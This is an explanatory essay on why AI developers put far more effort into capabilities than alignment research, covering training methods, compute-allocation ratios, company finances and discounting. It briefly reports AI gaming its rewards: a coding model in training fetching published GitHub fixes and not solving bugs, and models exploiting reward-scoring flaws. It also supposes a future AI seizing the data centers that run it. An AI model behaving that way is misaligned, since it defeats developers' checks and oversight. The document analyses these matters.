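# Why AI capabilities research attracts more effort than alignment research, and whether alignment can keep up

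## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Capabilities research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply. Alignment research aims to make those systems reliably try to do what people intend. It is part of safety research, which also includes preventing misuse, testing systems and keeping them secure. The companies that build the most advanced systems put far more effort into capabilities than into alignment. Many people who study the risks of AI think this imbalance is dangerous, because a very capable system that does not try to do what people intend could cause serious harm.

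Three claims make up a common argument about why the imbalance exists and whether it has to matter. They come from different authors:

1. Capabilities research pays at low levels of capability. A program that suggests the right line of code most of the time already saves a programmer some typing, so a company can sell it and spend the revenue on a better one.
2. General data is cheaper than preference data. Web text, code and measurements exist already, because people produced them for other reasons. Records of which AI behavior people judge better do not exist until somebody produces them for the purpose.
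3. Alignment may still keep up, if each unit of effort spent on it buys more progress than a unit spent on capabilities.

Any of these could be true without the others. If preference data became free tomorrow, capabilities research would still bring in money sooner.

Revenue also only partly explains what researchers choose to work on. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both aims, lists economic value alongside competition between companies, a technology culture that favors speed, the habit of writing papers around test scores, and the satisfaction of watching a model improve. The last two would influence university researchers even if they had no product to sell.

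The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the claim about the price of data, but only for preference data, which can be slow and expensive to collect in large, high-quality sets. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that alignment also carries over to new situations less well than capabilities do, a separate disadvantage that cheaper data would not remove.

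Suppose companies put E_c units of effort into capabilities and E_a into alignment, and each unit produces p_c of progress in capabilities or p_a in alignment. Alignment keeps pace when p_a × E_a is at least as large as p_c × E_c. If capabilities research got twenty times the effort, a unit of alignment work would have to produce at least twenty times as much progress as a unit of capabilities work. Nobody has a common scale for progress in the two fields, which this comparison requires.

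It also depends on every unit of effort being equally useful. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *A note about differential technological development*. He is responding to a related argument that a project advancing both fields is worth doing if it yields two units of alignment progress for one of capabilities. Soares argues that many people can do some alignment work side by side, but other work has to happen in sequence because each new idea builds on an older one that took years to mature. In his toy model, the sequential work takes 25 years and artificial general intelligence is 26 years away. This is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Research that brings it two years closer is then fatal, even if it completes all 900 years' worth of the parallel work, because only 24 years remain for the sequential work.

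### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. A coding assistant is a good example to follow through the stages of training because *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes in some detail how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba built one.

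In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues text without any particular tendency to be helpful. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one of Meta's base models supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of calendar pages. Tülu 3, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

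To build its coding assistant, the Qwen Team took an existing base model and continued this kind of training on trillions more tokens. Most came from public sources: web pages on programming, mathematics and education, and code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss their work. About 600 billion tokens consisted of whole code repositories, from which a model can learn how the files in a project depend on one another. This material is general data because nearly all the people who wrote it were doing something other than recording opinions about AI. Some of it needed preparation, so the team had an older model rewrite messy web pages as clean text. In a trial, this raised the score on one coding test from 54 to 63.

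Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The Qwen Team trained its model on examples of requests and good responses, a step known as supervised fine-tuning, which the team calls "the alignment stage". The team also sampled several answers to each request and had a judging model compare every pair for accuracy, usefulness and style. Such comparisons are called preference data, and the original technique relies on human judges to make them.

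Many developers use preference data to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). The usual recipe assumes that the scores predict choices in this way:

P(a judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being the one a judge prefers, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the judges' choices. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. As Lambert stresses, the score is at best a stand-in for what people want, so a developer who optimizes for it too hard gets answers with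 higher scores but no real improvement.

Code permits another kind of signal, a verifiable reward, which a program can check. The Qwen Team planted bugs in existing software projects and kept only those that made the project's own tests fail and whose removal made them pass again, which produced about 800,000 tasks. A model training on these tasks earns its reward when its repair passes the tests, so nobody has to read the repair. But passing the tests doesn't always mean that the model has worked out a correct repair. During training, the model began to fetch published fixes from GitHub instead of working them out, until the team blocked the commands that made this possible. Tests can also be too weak. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes another coding system trained on test results, cites earlier studies that found incorrect programs passing the tests meant to catch them.

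Pretraining needs the most data and computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while post-training needs a moderate amount of computing power and a great deal of human labor, though artificial data is reducing the labor. Lambert reports that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 147,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the model underneath. That share has since grown at leading developers. Not all post-training counts as alignment work, because much of the coding assistant's post-training taught it to fix bugs.

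### Where the line falls

The definitions of capabilities and alignment research sort work by its purpose, and the word "try" matters in them. Without it, alignment would mean getting a system to do what its designer intends. A chess program's designer intends it to win, so every stronger chess program would count as better aligned, and most capabilities research would count as alignment research. With "try" included, a program that tries to win but loses needs more capability, while one that could win but pursues something else has an alignment problem.

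Developing faster chips and better optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training) is clearly capabilities work. Both increase what a system can do, whatever it is trying to do. Extra computing power may be the main reason GPT-4 gave users what they wanted more often than GPT-3 did, but that would not show that the chips changed what the model was aiming at.

Research is hard to sort by its effects, although doing so would avoid having to guess at motives. Advances in understanding neural networks tend to be useful in many areas, often ones nobody foresaw. The standard example is RLHF, which researchers developed partly as an alignment technique but which also made models better at completing tasks. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who expects alignment to be extremely difficult may think most current alignment work is useless, or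 even harmful if it speeds up capabilities. Much machine-learning research improves performance on a narrow application and does little for either field.

Purpose is the better test, then, but three kinds of research show how much it leaves unsettled.

Training a model to follow its user's instructions fits the definition of alignment research exactly, and it also makes the model worth paying for. Standard tests do not separate alignment from capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capabilities score, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. It then measured how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on two tests of how much people like a model's answers. The correlation was 79 percent for MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations,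 and 62 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. Capabilities tests correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the two preference tests behave much like two more capabilities tests. A company could raise its "alignment" score on them just by training a larger model. This finding covers only two tests and the models of 2024, and a test for rare, dangerous behavior might give a different result.

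The Qwen Team found the same overlap when training a model to follow the command formats that different pieces of software require. When the team trained it on a wider variety of formats, with the amount of data held fixed, the model also got better at fixing bugs. Instruction following still counts as alignment research if work is classified by its purpose, but any tally that includes it will also include a lot of ordinary product development.

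**Interpretability** is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. Its purpose in alignment is to find out what a system is trying to do without relying on its behavior. The same knowledge might help engineers build stronger models, and some people in the field worry that it will speed up capabilities more than alignment. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* objects that this framing reduces two complicated things to single quantities. The evidence for the worry is thin so far. In the discussion of *A rocket interpretability analogy*, one participant denies that usefulness for capabilities explains much of interpretability's popularity, and suggests that its lack of such uses to date may even count against it. The participant says researchers choose interpretability because its projects are well defined and give quick feedback. If so, the appeal of tangible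 results affects how effort is divided within alignment research as well as between alignment and capabilities.

Reward-model training can be either capabilities or alignment research, depending on its purpose. *CodeScaler* (2026) presents a reward model that scores computer programs, so that developers can train a coding model without running every program it writes. Earlier attempts of this kind had trouble matching rewards from real tests, and the models in training sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring. This is capabilities research because the aim is correct code. Training the same sort of reward model on comparisons between honest and misleading answers, to make a model honest, would be alignment research. An outsider who saw only the budget line for reward models could not tell which kind of research it funded.

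### Effort, progress and behavior

"More effort" can refer to money, computing power or people, and a field can have more of one but less of another. A handful of researchers running large experiments can use more computing power than a hundred who work on theory. Money pays for both chips and salaries, so adding all three would count the same effort twice.

Headcounts, which seem the simplest measure, depend heavily on who is counted. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, compared about 300 technical safety researchers with 100,000 or more people in machine learning. That ratio of roughly 300 to 1 treats everyone who applies machine learning to a narrow problem as a capabilities researcher. The essay also compared the 7 or so researchers on just one alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with OpenAI's entire staff of about 400, a ratio nearer 60 to 1.

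Progress in research also differs from the behavior of any one model, and people who argue about whether alignment is keeping up often switch between the two. *AI capabilities research seems to be outpacing AI alignment research*, a 2023 note by the designer and researcher Andy Matuschak, records an impression that alignment had seen only a few smallish wins. It also records Matthew Barnett's reply that if alignment were falling behind, each new model should be more misaligned than the last, and that people don't see this. Matuschak answers that companies had not tried very hard to align their models until recently. If that is right, behavior could improve for a while simply because companies were applying methods that researchers already had. Research can also advance without changing how models behave, when researchers learn something important that no company has yet used.

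In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, is quite positive about the alignment of current models but very worried about future ones. Hubinger would consider the problem easy if every failure were easy to detect, because developers could then train each one away as it appeared. Hubinger is worried about failures that nobody can see in a model's behavior, and the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence about those.

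## How much more effort goes into capabilities?

Anthropic used about 16 times as much research computing power for other work as for safety research. This is the most direct measurement of the gap, but it covers one week at one company. The ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 1 to about 31 to 1, depending on what is counted. Figures for money and staff are even rougher because companies mostly report their total spending, not what it is for.

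### Spending on computing power

Computing power, or compute, made up more than half of Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

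The recent figure is reliable because it comes from accounts that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, draws on the amended filing and gives the exact amount as $9.863 billion. Anthropic spent $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more of it in the third quarter than in the first two combined. Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Anthropic attributed a fall in its profit margin that quarter mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, so its spending probably grew faster than its computing power. Its contracts also commit it to paying $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026.

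OpenAI spends more, but its figures are less certain. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, which roughly matches a financial statement made public through the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion and notes that close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, although some of that money may have paid for things other than compute.

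Outsiders have trouble estimating even the total for Google and Meta, because both companies divide their chips among AI research, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025.

These totals include more than capabilities research, because a company's compute bill also covers answering customers' requests and running safety experiments.

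### The share that goes to safety research

Developers do not routinely publish how they divide their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that they do so regularly, with outside auditors checking the split between AI research, safety research and customers.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a first attempt to measure the gap, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company allocates compute. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) from July 13 to 20 went to safety research. The ratio of other R&D to safety research was therefore about 16 to 1.

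Anthropic considers the 6 percent figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, which are programs that watch for misuse. Anthropic also describes the measurements as prototypes. Companies have no common method for producing them, and comparisons between companies would need independent verification.

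The figure can also understate the gap, because alignment is only one part of safety research. If alignment got half of the 6 percent, the ratio of capabilities to alignment would be about 31 to 1.

Six percent is very low by the standard that some prominent researchers have proposed. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety and ethical use should receive at least one third of AI R&D budgets (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). If that standard applied to compute, Anthropic would have to increase the share of its compute that goes to safety more than fivefold. But R&D budgets also pay for salaries, and safety's share of those may be larger.

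Anthropic's legal form leaves management a lot of freedom over the research budget. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing closely, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI. This is one critic's reading of a document written for investors, who may not want to hear about such sacrifices.

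### Leaving out customers

Many comparisons count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, including running models for customers. Serving customers doesn't make the next model stronger unless the company later trains on their conversations. Excluding this work lowers the ratio of capabilities to alignment effort by an amount that depends on how much compute it uses.

Gan reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan quotes Anthropic's filing elsewhere in the paper, so the developer may well be Anthropic. If it is, and if all the compute that customers don't use goes to R&D, safety research gets 6 percent of 73 percent, or about 4.4 percent of the company's compute. Everything else then gets about 22 times as much compute as safety research, or 16 times as much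 if serving customers is excluded.

Two other sets of numbers are useful for comparison, although neither is a measurement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a made-up example of a company's disclosure, in which 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 4 percent to other R&D, 19 percent to customers and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, with most of the remainder idle. Gan's economic model starts from an assumed split of 50 percent for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

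| Split of compute | Basis | Ratio with customers counted as capabilities | Ratio without customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026, with 73 percent outside customers | Partly measured | 22 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Dean and Larsen | Invented example | 21 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Gan | Assumption | 19 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The correction is therefore fairly small for a company that uses most of its compute for research, but it would be much larger for one that uses it mainly to serve customers.

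Older figures for Anthropic suggest a smaller research share, but they include salaries and other costs besides compute. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of the company's own projections that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion, or 42 percent, was for training models. It could not separate salaries from the total.

Assuming again that 73 percent of Anthropic's $9.863 billion went to R&D in the third quarter, and 6 percent of that to safety research, the company spent roughly $430 million on compute for safety research in three months. That is about as much as it spent on all its compute and infrastructure in 2023. So safety spending can grow very quickly while remaining a small share of R&D.

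### Counting RLHF as alignment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) serves both alignment and capabilities, and how it is counted can change the ratio more than leaving out customers does. Anthropic excluded such mixed work from its safety figure, so most of its RLHF is probably in the other 94 percent.

Suppose RLHF uses r percent of R&D compute, all of it currently on the capabilities side. Moving it to the safety side changes the ratio to

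(94 − r) / (6 + r)

If RLHF's share, r, is 5 percent, the ratio falls from 16 to 1 to about 8 to 1. At 20 percent it is about 3 to 1, and at 44 percent the two sides are equal. The real value of r is hard to estimate from outside. Lambert reports that all the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 used 5 percent as much compute as pretraining, but much of it rewarded correct answers to math and programming problems, which has little to do with human preferences. Much of the growth in reinforcement learning since then has also been in tasks that a program can check, so a high value of r seems unlikely.

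People who want to limit capabilities research instead count mixed work as capabilities. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that a limit fails if companies can get around it by describing their work differently. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They add that activities that use little compute hardly matter for this purpose.

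That rule makes sense for limiting compute, but it measures alignment effort poorly. It would count a project that made a model much more honest and slightly better at its job entirely as capabilities research. A company that wanted to look responsible would instead have an incentive to overcount its safety work. It could raise its reported safety share without doing new research by calling instruction-following work "alignment". Dean and Larsen warn that such misclassification can happen without any intent to deceive.

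Safeguard classifiers raise a similar problem. In Dean and Larsen's example, the classifiers use as much compute as all non-capabilities R&D, so counting them as safety work would lower the ratio from 16:1 to 8:1. But running a misuse filter is not research, and it doesn't change the model's goals.

### Researchers and outside funding

Compute is a poor measure of how many people work on each side. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so its 6 percent does not represent its total safety effort. A team studying a small model's internal computations might have twenty people and use very few chips.

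AI now does some of the labor too. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家. When Anthropic counted only the compute for R&D work done by AI, safety's share was about 12 percent, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1 and higher than its share of all compute. This figure is closer to a measure of AI labor because it excludes the large training runs that dominate the overall figure. It suggests that safety gets a larger share of labor than of compute, at least at Anthropic.

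Counts of human researchers are rough estimates. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the growth of the field, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, across companies, universities and nonprofits. That is twice the 300 given in the 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, although the two counts may use different definitions.

Dividing the leading companies' total staff by McAleese's count of 600 gives a misleading ratio. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* extends past hiring trends to July 2027 and gets about 26,000 employees at OpenAI and 11,000 each at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would make the ratio 80 to 1. That compares a forecast for three companies with an earlier count for the whole world, and it treats every lawyer and salesperson as a capabilities researcher. The forecast is also shaky. Its author calls the exercise reckless,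 and the same trends would give Anthropic 2.4 million employees by 2033.

Philanthropies and governments add relatively little money. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, announced about $40 million in grants for technical safety research in early 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July. These two programs aren't the total for the year, but on the rough estimate above, Anthropic alone would spend $40 million on compute for safety research in about nine days. Outside grants are too small to change the overall ratio much, though their value doesn't depend only on their size, because they mostly pay for people and can give researchers more independence than a company's own budget does.

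### Earlier ratios and OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

People often repeat a ratio of 100 to 1 without explaining what it compares. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave one version with a clear basis in 2021. Cotra estimated that effort on AI as a whole, at tens of billions of dollars a year, was roughly 100 times the effort on empirical alignment research of the sort Cotra was proposing, in which researchers try out alignment methods on real models. Cotra also expected general AI investment to grow faster in the short term.

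An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "about two" could mean anything from roughly 30 to 1 to 300 to 1. The estimate also compares a very broad category with a narrow one. A reader who replied to Cotra, crediting the argument to Justin Shovelain, objected that little of the money spent on AI goes to work "close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so the industry's total is not quite the right comparison. The 2023 essay's ratio of 300 to 1 has the same weakness. Neither number contradicts the 16 to 1 ratio at Anthropic, which compares safety research with other R&D within one company that says safety is central to its purpose.

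OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In July 2023 it formed a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised that team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the promised 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

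Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share of compute would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only compute that the company had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data center capacity grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If the team had kept a fifth of the 2023 capacity, its share of the total would have fallen to about 7 percent after one year and 2 percent after two. With another year of threefold growth, it would have been below 1 percent by the middle of 2026.

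## Why do weak AI systems already earn money?

Weak AI systems earn money because customers can keep the good answers and throw away the bad ones. But in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had costs of more than $2.50 for every dollar that customers paid them, and investors covered most of the difference. Even without profits, sales and investment give capabilities research a large advantage over research into failures that only much more capable systems could cause, which has few buyers so far.

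### How an unreliable system finds buyers

A coding assistant that suggests the next few lines of a program can be worth paying for even if most of its suggestions are wrong. Suppose that 30 percent are right, that a right one saves the programmer a minute, and that reading any suggestion takes 10 seconds. On average, each suggestion saves 18 seconds of work and takes 10 seconds to read, so the programmer gains 8 seconds. If the programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, a $10 monthly subscription pays for itself after 75 suggestions.

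These numbers are invented, but the condition behind them is general. A tool is worth using, before its price, when

p × b > c

where p is the chance that an answer is right, b is the benefit of a right answer, and c is the cost of checking one. If checking a suggestion took 40 seconds instead of ten, the assistant would have to be right more than two thirds of the time. Mistakes that slip through, such as a wrong figure in a tax return, raise the bar further.

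More capable systems are right more often, so more tasks meet the condition. They can also finish longer tasks, so each success saves hours instead of a minute. Customers will pay extra for this. Harrison Rolfes of the data company PitchBook argues in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* that one of Anthropic's more expensive models can cost less per completed task than cheaper rivals, because users don't have to repeat the request or pay someone to correct the result.

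The developer can then spend the revenue on computing power and researchers for the next model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. Investors speed up the loop by paying for the next model before customers do. Competition also pushes developers to continue, because a company that stops improving its model can expect to earn less from it. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that cheaper rivals may be the reason.

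Suppose a laboratory finds a way to prevent an AI system far more capable than today's from taking control of the data centers that run it. A customer who uses AI to write code today doesn't have such a system and has little reason to pay for the protection. The laboratory would also have trouble proving that its method works, because there are no failures of this kind for it to reduce. A programmer, by contrast, can find out in an afternoon whether a coding assistant is any good. Some alignment work does sell because it fixes faults that customers already notice, but protection against a takeover doesn't have a market yet.

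### From GPT-3 to coding agents

OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020. Customers' software sent the model text and received a continuation. The continuations were often wrong or incoherent, but they were good enough for drafting advertisements. In June 2022, GitHub began charging programmers $10 a month for Copilot, a coding assistant that used an OpenAI model.

Quite weak systems had buyers, but those buyers didn't pay much in total. GPT-3 brought in tens of millions of dollars a year at most, according to an estimate by You and Bye. OpenAI reportedly took in $28 million in all of 2022, including the first month of ChatGPT. Revenue on that scale could not have paid for the research that followed.

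ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue to a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. Revenue reached $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that Zitron describes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). You and Bye suggest that revenue jumps when models become good enough for a new kind of use, then grows more slowly once most interested users have adopted it. They think coding agents, which carry out multi-step programming tasks on their own, passed such a threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

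Anthropic's sales fit that account. Its revenue grew from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). According to the company's amended filing, revenue then rose to $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

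OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, after a slower period. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the recovery to demand for its business products and newer models.

Some of this growth comes from better models and some from people and companies adopting existing ones, and You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. The record is good evidence that a few large gains in capability opened new markets, but much weaker evidence about the value of each small gain.

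The two companies' figures are also hard to compare. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. Many reports use run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year and can be badly wrong. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially* that the *Financial Times* lowered its figure for OpenAI's run rate in October 2026 from about $68 billion to $50 billion. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, which is equivalent to $40 billion a year.

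### Revenue, operating profit and net profit

Revenue is what customers pay. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research, computing power and salaries. Net profit also accounts for interest, taxes and changes in the value of what the company owes its investors. At AI companies, those changes have been large enough to make net profit a poor measure of how the business is doing.

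| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Net result | Share of operating costs that revenue covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | −$8.8 billion | −$5.1 billion | 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | −$38.5 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | −$8.1 billion | −$42 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | −$0.7 billion | −$80.7 billion | 96% |
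| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$23.3 billion | 97% |

The OpenAI figures come from Zitron, and Anthropic's 2026 figures come from Rijo. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from a draft of its filing that Reuters reviewed, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. It still had a small loss for the first half of the year because it lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The charge used no cash, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

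Compute cannot explain the net loss of $23.3 billion that quarter. The $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure was well below its revenue, and the operating loss already includes it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the main components:

- $21.936 billion from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar agreements with investors
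- $0.567 billion from the operating loss
- about $0.8 billion from everything else, by subtraction

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $100 on such terms and the company's value then doubles, the shares it may have to hand over are worth about $200. Its accountants record a $100 loss, although no money has left the company. Losses of this kind made up about 94 percent of Anthropic's net loss, mostly because investors had come to value the company more highly. They also made up $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the first six of those months.

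Companies also publish "adjusted" results, which leave out costs they choose to exclude. Anthropic reached an adjusted operating profit of $2.463 billion for the third quarter by excluding the donations and pay in shares. Pay in shares is a real cost because it gives employees part of the company, so the unadjusted loss is the better measure of whether the business pays for itself.

There are at least three figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss. The operating loss, $20.92 billion, is the best of these three for judging whether customers cover the company's costs. The net loss was $38.53 billion, which includes a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' stakes and excludes the part of the loss that OpenAI assigned to other owners. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) describes a third figure, about $8 billion, as a better reflection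 of the underlying business. But that figure also leaves out pay in shares and computing credits from Microsoft, according to 赵's *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (2026).

According to Zitron's figures, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025 even if it had spent nothing on research and development. It took in $5.6 billion more than it cost to provide its services, but it spent $7.3 billion on sales, marketing and administration. Research and development cost another $19.2 billion.

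OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell from 150 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 109 percent in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). In dollars, the loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock compensation.

Anthropic came close to covering its operating costs only in 2026, with systems that carry out long programming tasks on their own. OpenAI has not yet come close. Nobody has shown that a developer can profit from models as weak as GPT-3 while also paying for the research behind them.

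### Who pays for the next model

Until recently, investors provided more money than customers did. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Customers paid the company roughly $38 billion from the start of 2024 through September 2026. Much of the investors' money is therefore available for future models. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic raised money in February 2026, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the money would go toward AI models and products for businesses.

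Revenue still matters a great deal because it helps persuade investors. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, 16 days after disclosing its operating loss. The company itself was selling about 956 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $79 billion before fees. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The offering was the largest ever (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). OpenAI, which had much larger operating losses, raised $122 billion earlier in the year.

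Investors can also lose confidence quickly. When the *Financial Times* corrected its figure for OpenAI's run rate, the Nasdaq stock index fell 1.25 percent, and shares in several companies that supply AI developers with chips or computing power fell further.

The loop could slow down for the same reason. At its latest quarterly revenue, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year, which is less than the $69.8 billion due under its contracts by September 2027, even before salaries and other costs. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that the company's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to justify its longer commitments, and warns that demand for its coding products may be close to saturation. If so, Anthropic would depend on its investors again.

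Claude already does part of Anthropic's research. According to Rijo, Anthropic's amended filing warns that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. Better models would then directly help to produce their successors, even if they didn't bring in more revenue.

### What a payoff in eight years is worth

Money that arrives later is worth less to a company than money it has now, because it could invest the money in the meantime. A payoff of A dollars in t years has a present value of

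A / (1 + r)^t

where r, the discount rate, is the yearly return that the company could expect elsewhere. Suppose a company can spend a budget on a feature that earns $100 million now, or on protection that prevents $100 million of losses in eight years. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the protection is worth 100 / 1.2⁸, or about $23 million. It would have to prevent $430 million of losses to be worth as much as the feature.

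The result depends heavily on both the date and the rate. This is what $100 million of avoided losses is worth today, in millions of dollars:

| Discount rate | In 2 years | In 4 years | In 8 years | In 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 91 | 82 | 68 | 48 |
| 10% | 83 | 68 | 47 | 24 |
| 20% | 69 | 48 | 23 | 6 |
| 30% | 59 | 35 | 12 | 2 |

Even at a discount rate of 20 percent a year, protection against a danger two years away keeps more than two thirds of its value. Discounting therefore can't explain much of the gap between capabilities and alignment for anyone who expects dangerously capable systems within two years.

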